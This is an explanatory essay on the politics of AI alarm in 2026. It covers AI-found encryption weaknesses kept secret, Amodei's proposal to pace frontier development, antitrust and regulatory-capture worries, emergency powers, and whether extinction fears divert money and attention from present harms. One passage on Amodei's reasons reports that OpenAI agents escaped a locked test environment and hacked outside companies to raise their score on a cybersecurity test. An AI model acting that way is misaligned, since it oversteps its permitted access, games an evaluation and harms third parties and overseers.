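Two alarms about encryption came within days of each other in late 2026. The first followed two weeks of rumors, including false claims that someone had broken RSA, a widely used encryption method. On November 30 Anthropic published four papers, one of which described how a future quantum computer could attack new encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers. Outside cryptographers could read the work and saw no threat to existing encryption. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the attack would need many times more operations than there are atoms in the universe.

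The second alarm came without a paper, when the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of classified systems on December 2 to move to the new standards faster. It did so because AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries that affected encryption in use. Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement published on December 5 (Anthropic, 2026) that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They withheld their methods, the names of the affected algorithms and the exact dates of the discoveries. Both companies had consulted the government on what to disclose and when.

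There is a good case for this secrecy. A quick software patch can't repair a mathematical weakness, so organizations have to replace the affected algorithm wherever they use it. Even Anthropic and OpenAI expect their own switch to continue into the first half of 2027. Publishing the methods sooner would help attackers, and naming the algorithms would show them where to look. The companies also warned that American labs are not the only ones doing research, so secrecy may help only for a limited time.

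Outsiders could verify very little. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the discovery new and valid. But the center learned of it from its US partner through classified channels, and Whitehouse would not identify the algorithms. The separate discoveries at two competing companies are better evidence that the weaknesses are real, although the public has only the companies' word that they worked separately.

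Experts who did not know the secret looked for clues. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes how the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda studied which algorithms the NSA's guidance flagged and inferred that an ordinary computer might be able to attack 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the internet. The security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source that one of these curves, P-256, was "broken", a word cryptographers use more broadly than most people do. The blogger int08h (2026), in *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked*, agreed that the curve was probably weaker than people had assumed, but had no idea by how much.

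Official messages added to the confusion. According to *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (Tangermann, 2026), the NSA wrote of a "significant threat", combining the new discoveries with older concerns about quantum computers. On the same day, the NSA and two other government offices said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Bitcoin fell sharply and shares in cybersecurity companies rose while investors tried to understand the warnings, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026).

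Soghoian, a security researcher, fears that panic will lead organizations to change their encryption without enough planning and testing, which would cost more and could shut down important systems. Organizations already planned to switch in preparation for quantum computers, so if the weaknesses prove minor, not all of that money will be wasted, and the harm will come mainly from rushing.

The companies might be able to give better evidence without publishing their methods. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that outsiders can easily check an attack that runs in a few hours, because they can see whether it recovers secret keys. In principle, outsiders could send the companies a test key to break without seeing the method. This would not work for an attack that is faster than earlier ones but still too slow to run. Experts would then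 need to examine the proof, and even if a computer had checked it, someone would have to confirm that it proves the right statement.

Another possibility is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces others that a claim is true without revealing why. Bischoff reports in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* that Google used this approach to prevent misuse of a quantum computing result, but that it backfired.

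Anthropic publishes some of its security findings. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and on a weakened form of the AES cipher. Neither these attacks nor the one in the November papers affected systems in use, and the company withheld the findings that did. This suggests that its secrecy depends on who could get hurt, and that security language alone does not lead it to hide everything.

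OpenAI may have gone further than withholding results. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems that might break cryptography, according to a report by *The Information* that int08h quotes. This could prevent a dangerous leak, but it could also leave a weakness undiscovered until an attacker finds it. A few days later, OpenAI signed the joint statement, which defends this kind of research on the grounds that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act.

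## Who gains authority when AI is treated as an emergency?

Secrecy gives power to the people who know the secret, and critics fear that treating AI as an emergency would also concentrate authority more directly. A few companies could gain a say in how fast the whole industry moves, and governments could gain powers over AI that they would keep after the alarm passed.

### Amodei's plan to slow the industry

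The dispute centers on a proposal by Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His first reason was that AI had advanced much faster since about the summer, mostly because companies were using AI to build the next generation of AI. His second was that in July OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

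Amodei wants to slow AI progress without stopping training. He wrote that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks of later ones, but he now believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Under his plan, each company would give outside evaluators employee-level access so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and democratic governments would also try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access and promised them desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish their findings, according to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*.

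In November, Amodei turned the plan into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes its five principles:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they start to train a new frontier model or begin using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or testers whom they license, would test every frontier model. The government could block a model's release, and even its training or internal use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
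- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A "speed limit" would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. For example, a company might have to wait before using a much more capable model to build its successors.
- The law would also moderate how fast the industry as a whole advances.

Anthropic had already adopted a 14-day waiting period of this kind, and it delayed training its next model from November to January.

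The sequel would give the government much more authority than the September essay would. In September, Amodei mainly wanted governments to let companies coordinate, but by November he wanted governments to be able to stop a company from training a model. Such decisions should follow a well-defined administrative process, he wrote, to prevent arbitrary or secret judgments.

### How safety rules can serve the companies

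Regulatory capture occurs when an agency that should protect the public comes to serve the industry it regulates. This rarely takes bribery. Companies know far more about their products than officials do, so officials rely on them for advice. The details of a rule may be worth billions of dollars to a company, while an ordinary citizen has too little at stake to study them, so the people who show up to argue about the rule mostly work for the industry. Some officials also hope to work in the industry later.

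The resulting rules often suit firms that are already large. If tests and audits cost every developer $20 million a year, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in sales and 20% for one with $100 million. An emergency can also make it easier for the industry to capture its regulators, because officials who have to act within weeks have little time to consult anyone outside it. If the evidence is secret, few outsiders could help them anyway.

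Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, thinks Amodei's plan invites this outcome. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that all the proposals benefit Anthropic, which was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares. Amodei had cited the supervisors who work inside some banks as a precedent for embedded evaluators. Karpf replies that these supervisors are effective only because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines.

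Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so evaluators who earned a fifth of that would eventually apply to work there. If they earned as much as Anthropic's staff, the money would probably come from the company's investors. He compares the arrangement to Enron's relationship with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop Enron's fraud.

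Amodei answers part of this criticism in the sequel. He now says that no one should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves, and he wants the testing and the evaluators to be mandatory. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that obeying the rules should not shield a company from lawsuits. A company that only wanted to protect itself would probably have asked for a single weak federal standard and immunity from lawsuits. But Karpf's point about salaries still stands, because a legal mandate does not change what an evaluator could earn by joining the company.

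Matthew Petti, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason, makes the broader charge that safety advocates would leave AI in the hands of "an unaccountable monopoly". He says a ban on uncontrolled research would prevent the public from understanding AI and from getting the technology it needs to defend itself against harmful uses. His most dramatic example is *AI 2027*, a pair of scenarios by AI safety researchers. In the happier one, the US government forces all the AI companies to merge under presidential control. But that scenario is fictional, and Amodei's plan would leave the companies separate.

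"Monopoly" also describes the present market poorly. In March 2026, Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, counted at least five frontier companies and said they overtook one another every week, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). A more realistic fear is that safety rules would protect these few companies from newcomers and from each other.

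How much a speed limit would protect the leading companies depends on its design. If every developer may improve its models only at a fixed rate, a company that is six months behind stays six months behind. If the limit applies only to the most capable models, followers can catch up while the leader waits. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would let companies do safety work without giving up commercial advantage. Keeping that advantage makes cooperation more attractive to the leaders, but their smaller competitors have reason to fear it.

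### The request for an antitrust waiver

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to improve products more slowly looks very much like such a restraint. If the danger were imaginary, the agreement would make nobody safer, but customers would wait longer for better products and the companies would save money on research.

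*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on September 12, 2026. Amodei had asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that competitors could hold certain safety talks. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, then said his company would not wait for a waiver, and its policy chief said it had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

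Less than a week after the endorsements, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging an illegal agreement to slow down and seeking triple damages, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). The complaint relies almost entirely on the executives' public statements and press reports. It does not allege that the safety concerns are fake, and it doesn't need to, because in 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected the National Society of Professional Engineers' argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe engineering.

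The request also met resistance in Washington. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for exemptions while they lobby for new rules, as Godoy reported in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (2026). Ferguson was speaking personally and did not name Anthropic. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption, much broader than the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse", though they too see a place for safety talks and propose a way to structure them.

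There is, however, a serious argument for protecting AI companies from antitrust suits when they cooperate on safety. An article in Lawfare points out that the possibility of a lawsuit can deter cautious companies from cooperating at all, in a market that already rewards cutting corners on safety. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) similarly presents joint work as a way to avoid a race to the bottom. A company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals, so it may be willing to slow down only if they do too. Congress has already given companies some antitrust protection when they share information about cyberattacks, and it could do the same for AI safety.

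Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reject a formal exemption, and many would prefer guidance from the antitrust agencies. For example, a group of companies can describe its plans to the Justice Department and ask whether the department would object. One expert warned that industries have long used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Guidance seems the better choice if the alarm might be false, because an agency can withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal a law. Guidance could also cover the exchange of test results but not release dates.

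The fear of a cartel may be exaggerated. Hoffman (2026), in *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely*, notes that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, does not want to join one and that technology executives are fiercely competitive. If Meta stayed out, customers could turn to a company that had not slowed down. Meta's absence would also undermine the slowdown as a safety measure.

### Sincere warnings can still pay

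Some critics suspect that companies invented the danger to win favorable rules. Alexander replies, in the blog post on the "corporate plot" theory, that the warnings are older than the companies and that many outsiders share them. The record supports this. The statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, half a century before OpenAI was founded, and many of the academics who gave high estimates in the surveys have no AI company to promote. Amodei was writing about AI risks by 2016, several years before he helped found Anthropic.

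Alexander's argument is good evidence that the people who give the warnings believe them, but weak evidence about who would benefit from the response. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how American Baptists supported laws against Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, while bootleggers profited because the laws closed their legal competitors. The Baptists' sincerity did not reduce the bootleggers' profits, and it probably made the laws easier to pass. An AI company can play both roles if its staff honestly fear the technology and its investors gain from the rules.

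A company's motive matters when officials decide how far to trust its account of the danger. When judging a proposed rule, it is more useful to ask how the rule would affect smaller developers and customers if the danger turned out to be small.

### What the US government has done so far

No US president has declared a national emergency over the risk of extinction from AI. The Trump administration has mostly opposed new regulation, and one public affairs scholar told Stanton that it may veto what the incoming Democratic Congress passes. The government has still gained influence over AI companies in several ways, and fear of superintelligence explains only some of them.

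The Trump administration's harshest action against an American AI company had a different cause. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant to keep untrustworthy suppliers out of military systems, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Anthropic sued over the designation, and early rulings were mixed.

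Before the designation, officials had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic lift its restrictions. The 1950 law lets the president direct private production for national defense without declaring a national emergency. President Biden had used it in 2023 as the basis for the reporting requirements in his executive order on AI. Amodei called the Defense Department's two threats contradictory because one treated the company as a security risk and the other treated its model as essential to security.

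This dispute shows that officials can put heavy pressure on an AI company without declaring an emergency. It is weak evidence that talk of extinction leads to such pressure, because the government was objecting to a company's limits on the use of its own model. But it does show a risk in Amodei's later proposal, which would let officials block a model as an unacceptable danger. Officials could use that power to pressure a company in a similar dispute, which is a strong reason to insist on published criteria and appeals to a court.

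Concern about safety played a larger part in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with Trump on September 29, 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. According to Amodei, the Accord calls for steps similar to the embedded evaluators. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

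The Accord restricts companies far less than a licensing law would, and if the alarm is false, its main direct cost is paying the auditors. Its weakness is that the companies and the White House settled the terms between themselves, without debate or approval by Congress. Karpf's question about who pays the evaluators also applies to these auditors, because the companies hire them.

### Powers that critics fear or politicians propose

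Emergency powers legally allow a government to act with fewer checks than usual, but only after it declares an emergency. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier argues that fears about AI can make such powers seem normal before any emergency occurs. Officials and voters get used to the idea that AI is too dangerous for ordinary lawmaking, so they object less when a president acts alone.

This concern has some precedent. In August 2023 President Biden declared a national emergency over foreign rivals' progress in sensitive technologies, including AI, and used it to restrict American investment in China. The threat was a military rival rather than uncontrollable AI. Such declarations can last for decades. The one President Carter issued in 1979, after Iranian students took American diplomats hostage, was still in force more than 45 years later.

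Supporters of faster action reasonably complain that ordinary politics is too slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, a character in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. A legislature that takes years to pass a law could miss the chance to act on a warning about a technology that changes every few months. But this complaint is also a standard step in securitization, and a president could make it when the alarm is false.

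Events so far have only partly fit Frazier's prediction. Sanders used the language of emergency to support a bill, and Amodei used the language of urgency to ask for legislation, but both would leave the decision to Congress. A law Congress writes before a disaster may contain better safeguards than powers a president improvises after one. Frazier's argument would be much stronger if a president cited the risk of superintelligence to seize control of data centers, or to order companies to stop training without a law that clearly allowed it.

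The most far-reaching proposal in Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligence, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. It would also ban systems with the "precursor" traits it lists as steps toward superintelligence. A November 2026 article in Reason, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...*, argues that the bill would make existing systems illegal.

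If the alarm is false, the precursor list could do far more harm than the ban on superintelligence, because precursor traits could appear in ordinary products. Someone would have to decide which systems have those traits. If the new department did, its officials would gain power over a large industry and have a professional interest in believing that the danger was real. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. That ban would probably affect fewer products, but someone would still have to judge how much of a company's research its AI had done.

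### The case against nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor give the most developed argument that emergency measures would concentrate power and so make society less safe. They oppose nonproliferation, which includes licenses for powerful models, bans on open-weight models and controls on chips. Each of their four main claims is open to challenge.

One objection to licensing AI developers and banning open-weight models is that both reduce competition. A license keeps out developers who can't afford it, and a ban removes models that anyone can download. But frontier training is so expensive that only a few companies do it anyway, so a license for frontier models might exclude hardly anyone. A ban on open-weight models would affect many more people, including the researchers and small firms that rely on them.

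Narayanan and Kapoor argue that dependence on a few models creates single points of failure, and they compare this to the worms that spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. But a popular open-weight model can create the same dependence, and its maker cannot force users to fix their copies. A company that runs its model on its own servers, by contrast, can fix a flaw for all its customers at once. Attacks that work on one model also often work on others, so having more models protects less than the comparison suggests.

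The next claim is that enforcement must become steadily stricter. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and better methods and cheaper hardware keep lowering the cost. A government that begins by monitoring a few enormous data centers would later have to monitor smaller ones, and eventually perhaps ordinary businesses and researchers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* lends some support to this claim, although it takes the opposite side of the debate. It proposes restricting dangerous AI research as well as the scale of training, because better methods can make up for fewer chips.

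Whether enforcement has to spread depends on what the rule is for. If a government wants to slow only the most advanced models, it can keep watching the few companies that build them and let older capabilities spread. If it wants to keep everyone below a fixed level of capability permanently, it will have to watch more and more people as falling costs bring that level within their reach. People who fear superintelligence usually want the permanent limit, so Narayanan and Kapoor's warning applies more to them than to supporters of a temporary slowdown like the one Amodei wants.

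Narayanan and Kapoor also believe that nonproliferation makes society brittle. If a government relies on keeping a model out of the wrong hands, a single leak of the model's weights can defeat the policy, and officials may have neglected other defenses. They prefer resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. But restriction and resilience can go together, as they did in Project Glasswing. Their argument is strongest where money or staff are short, or where officials treat restriction as a complete solution.

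The argument as a whole works better for misuse and ordinary accidents than for loss of control. Someone who believes any frontier developer could accidentally release an uncontrollable system will want fewer developers. If five developers each had an independent 1% chance of causing such a disaster, the chance of at least one would be about 5%. With fifty developers, it would be nearly 40%. These figures are invented, and real developers would not fail independently, since they use similar methods and copy each other's mistakes. But resilience is of little use against a disaster that nobody survives, so Narayanan and Kapoor's case depends on their view that such a disaster is very unlikely.

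### Would power concentrate anyway?

Supporters of regulation can argue that an unregulated race is just as likely to concentrate power. Frontier models require huge numbers of chips and scarce experts, which favors rich companies. If AI can speed up its own improvement, the first company to reach that point might also gain a permanent lead over its rivals. Amodei worries that authoritarian governments could build powerful AI first. Even Karpf, who distrusts Amodei's plan, describes the current race between a handful of unrestrained companies as a recipe for the worst outcomes.

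Baasch counted five frontier companies before the September essay, the Accord and the superintelligence bill, so critics cannot blame that degree of concentration on any of the three. They would have to show that emergency framing added to it. One sign would be a growing gap between the leading companies and everyone else after a licensing rule took effect, if rising training costs could not explain it. Comparing countries with and without such a rule would help, but the comparison would be limited because the same few American and Chinese companies supply much of the world.

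The terms of any antitrust waiver would provide more direct evidence. A waiver that covered only test results and incident reports would do little to protect the leading companies, but one that let them agree on release dates or how fast to improve their products could protect them a great deal. It would also be evidence if companies kept the waiver, or a licensing agency kept its powers, after research had shown that a particular danger was small.

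The clearest evidence about governments would be a case in which officials gained authority because of extinction risk and then used it for an unrelated purpose, such as punishing a company that refused a military contract. Officials used similar methods in the dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department, but the authority they used did not come from fear of extinction.

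## Does concern about extinction draw attention and money away from present harms?

An alarm that gives nobody new powers could still do harm if it drew attention away from problems that AI already causes, such as discrimination, fraud and injury to vulnerable users. AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that investigates automated decisions, argues in detail that this has happened. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, its head of journalism, Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026), compares AI companies with the cigarette industry. Tobacco executives responded to damaging evidence in 1953 by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril says AI executives instead talk about future disasters, which makes discrimination and deepfakes look minor.

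Present harms could also be neglected even if everyone is sincere. Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for AlgorithmWatch, criticize people who rank causes by expected value and count all future generations, so that even a 1% chance of extinction outweighs any harm to people alive today. A funder who reasoned this way would always rank preventing extinction above investigating a biased hiring tool. Müller and Spielkamp conclude that the two concerns cannot simply share the agenda, because this reasoning is designed to override concern about present harms.

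The argument combines three claims that need different evidence, and any of them could be true without the others. Talk of extinction might make the public care less about present harms, take research money away from work on them, or use up the time of lawmakers who would otherwise have acted on them.

### Public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about public concern in three online experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

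Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how large their impact would be. The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the average ratings. An asterisk marks a change that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for testing many hypotheses.

| Rating | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000 people) | Study 3 (4,800 people) |
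|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | Not measured | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | Not measured | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

In the first study, reading about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing immediate harm, which is the opposite of distraction. Only the second study showed any sign of distraction, with the rated impact of immediate harms falling by 0.42 points. That drop narrowly missed significance after adjustment (P = 0.051), and the larger third study did not reproduce it. Participants in the third study also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

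A few alarming headlines therefore do not seem to make people care less about bias or job losses. But participants rated each danger separately and could rate both highly, whereas a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose. The experiments also measured reactions to five headlines rather than to years of news coverage, and took place more than two years before the wave of extinction warnings in September 2026. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants about petitions and AI policies, but the main text of their article covers only the ratings.

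*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a blog post, treats the experiments as proof that the distraction claim is false. This goes too far. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

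People who fear a catastrophe may have a reason to talk about present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs, relationships or mental health raised concern about AI. They argue that campaigns centered on extinction have not produced lasting public engagement.

Critics also find the timing of the warnings suspicious. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, notes that executives renewed them in September 2026 just as opposition was growing to data centers and to AI in classrooms. But that opposition grew after three years of prominent extinction warnings, which evidently had not stopped people from organizing against other harms.

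### Research money

Spending on catastrophic AI risk is growing fast. The largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety research, security and the training of new specialists. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders whose expected giving for 2026 adds up to about $1.85 billion, compared with roughly $570 million in 2025. Both totals are rough because some money passes between the listed funders and is counted twice, and the 2025 figures are incomplete.

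Spending on present harms is harder to add up. One large program is Humanity AI, in which ten foundations, including Ford, Mozilla and MacArthur, have pledged $500 million over five years, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. That averages $100 million a year, about 5% of what the 13 safety funders expect to give in 2026. According to the Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026), Humanity AI's shared fund had awarded only $8 million by May 2026 and set aside another $10 million for an open call, although the foundations also make their own grants.

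This comparison can mislead in both directions. Humanity AI also covers education, the arts and the future of work, so not all of its money goes to harms that are already happening. The comparison also leaves out work on present harms by universities, regulators and the companies' own anti-fraud teams. Research on these harms continues. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counts 1,778 papers on fairness and discrimination in its sample. But it also points out that leading developers' frameworks define safety in a way that excludes most of this work, so a company could expand its "safety" budget without spending more on discrimination.

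Catastrophic-risk research takes money from work on present AI harms only if its funders would otherwise have spent the money there, so even a large gap in spending does not prove diversion. None of the ten Humanity AI foundations is among Manifund's 13 funders, and Coefficient's other grants suggest that it would have spent the money on other causes. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) that it spends less on American democracy partly because that cause is less neglected than others. Coefficient also funds farm animal welfare and has committed $1 billion to GiveWell, which looks for cost-effective ways to save and improve lives (GiveWell, *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment*, 2026).

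If Coefficient stopped funding work on extinction risk, malaria prevention would probably gain far more money than research on biased algorithms. A false alarm could therefore harm people who have never encountered an AI system. AI safety received roughly a third of Coefficient's giving in 2025 and will receive about half of the $2 billion it expects to give in 2026. Its spending on health and animal welfare is also growing, so if AI safety takes money from those causes, their funding is growing more slowly than it otherwise might.

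Competition for money is more direct at the OpenAI Foundation, which Manifund expects to give about $250 million in 2026. One of the foundation's programs covers both the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people, so more money for one can mean less for the other. By November 1 the foundation had not published a list of these grants, so outsiders could not see how it was dividing the money.

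Researchers may be scarcer than money. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) finds that some methods, such as tracing the internal workings of a neural network, are almost entirely confined to safety research, while ethics researchers pay much more attention to bias, working conditions and the environment. Established experts cannot easily switch fields, but students can choose between them. Coefficient encourages the groups it funds to offer higher salaries, which could draw new graduates away from work on present harms even if no foundation changed its budget.

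Smith cites an estimate that share sales by Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in new charitable assets. Many of the new donors have no long-established programs to protect, so arguments about extinction may influence them more than they influence the Ford Foundation.

### Lawmakers' time

Institutions as well as activists worry that lawmakers will be distracted. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that the journal *Nature* urged people in 2023 to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Britain's House of Lords has warned that exaggerated fears for humanity's survival must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

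Kayser-Bril's main example is the European Union. In September 2023, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated a warning about extinction and then praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. Within months, Kayser-Bril writes, she was pushing to weaken much of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. But this sequence does not show that the warning caused the push. The EU adopted the act in 2024, about a year after the 2023 statement on extinction risk, and the law still contained extensive protections against present harms.

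The EU later delayed some of those protections. The act classifies certain uses of AI as high-risk, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan, and requires safeguards such as human oversight. Most of these requirements were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July moved them to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

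When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it said that the technical standards companies needed were late, that some countries had not yet appointed authorities to enforce the rules, and that going ahead anyway would raise companies' costs. The proposal was part of a broader effort to simplify EU digital rules and make European firms more competitive. The Commission's explanation did not mention extinction. It may have had other reasons that it did not state, but the lobbying was also about costs. Dozens of European companies, including Airbus, had publicly asked for a two-year pause that summer.

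Critics can still point out that the act's duties for makers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which cover risks such as loss of control, took effect on schedule in August 2025. This might reflect the EU's priorities, but a simpler explanation is that experts had already finished a code of practice for those models, while separate standards bodies were still working on the high-risk rules. The distraction claim would be much stronger if the Commission had moved staff from the high-risk rules to the general-purpose ones.

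The amendment that delayed the EU's high-risk duties, which protect against present harms, also added a new protection of this kind. It banned "nudification" apps, which create fake nude images of real people, and the ban began to apply on December 2, 2026.

American legislatures have also dealt with both kinds of risk at about the same time. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law on catastrophic risks from frontier models in September 2025 and, two weeks later, a law on companion chatbots that requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. New York's rules for companion chatbots took effect in November 2025, a month before its governor signed a frontier-model law. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, while the Sanders bill on superintelligence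 is still in committee in Congress.

These cases are evidence against a simple crowding-out effect, although nobody can know what the legislatures would have passed without the extinction debate. The successful laws mostly protect children or victims of sexual images, who are easy to identify and attract sympathy from every party. Discrimination is harder to see, because applicants rejected by a biased tool may never find out why. If talk of extinction displaces anything, it is more likely to displace slow technical work on rules for hiring and lending than a ban on nudification apps.

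Müller and Spielkamp cite an Open Philanthropy fellowship as an example of influence inside Congress. It placed Max Katz with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's 2023 AI forums. This shows that the funder had access, but the forums' subjects do not suggest that extinction dominated the agenda. One of the nine forums dealt mainly with doomsday scenarios, while others covered jobs, elections, privacy and copyright.

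### When present harms build up

The distraction claim depends on present harms and existential risk being separate problems. Many people who fear extinction also treat them as separate. In 2023 Hinton said that the concerns of Timnit Gebru, a prominent researcher on AI ethics, were not as "existentially serious" as his own. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), argues against this division.

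In the usual picture of AI catastrophe, which Kasirzadeh calls *decisive*, a single cause, such as a superintelligence with the wrong goal, leads to an abrupt disaster that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. In an *accumulative* catastrophe, many AI systems cause smaller disruptions, which interact and gradually weaken society's ability to recover. Eventually, an event that a healthier society would have survived causes a permanent collapse.

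A scenario set in 2040 illustrates the idea. Deepfakes have made public debate almost impossible, surveillance has destroyed trust in governments, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash and riots follow. People no longer believe official information, so governments cannot coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

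The scenario is a thought experiment and provides no evidence of how likely such a collapse is. To the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without humanity dying out, Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing COVID-19 as a local crisis that quickly became global. But societies recovered from the pandemic, so it shows how fast a shock can spread without showing that the damage would be permanent. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers still need simulations and ways to recognize when accumulating harms are becoming dangerous.

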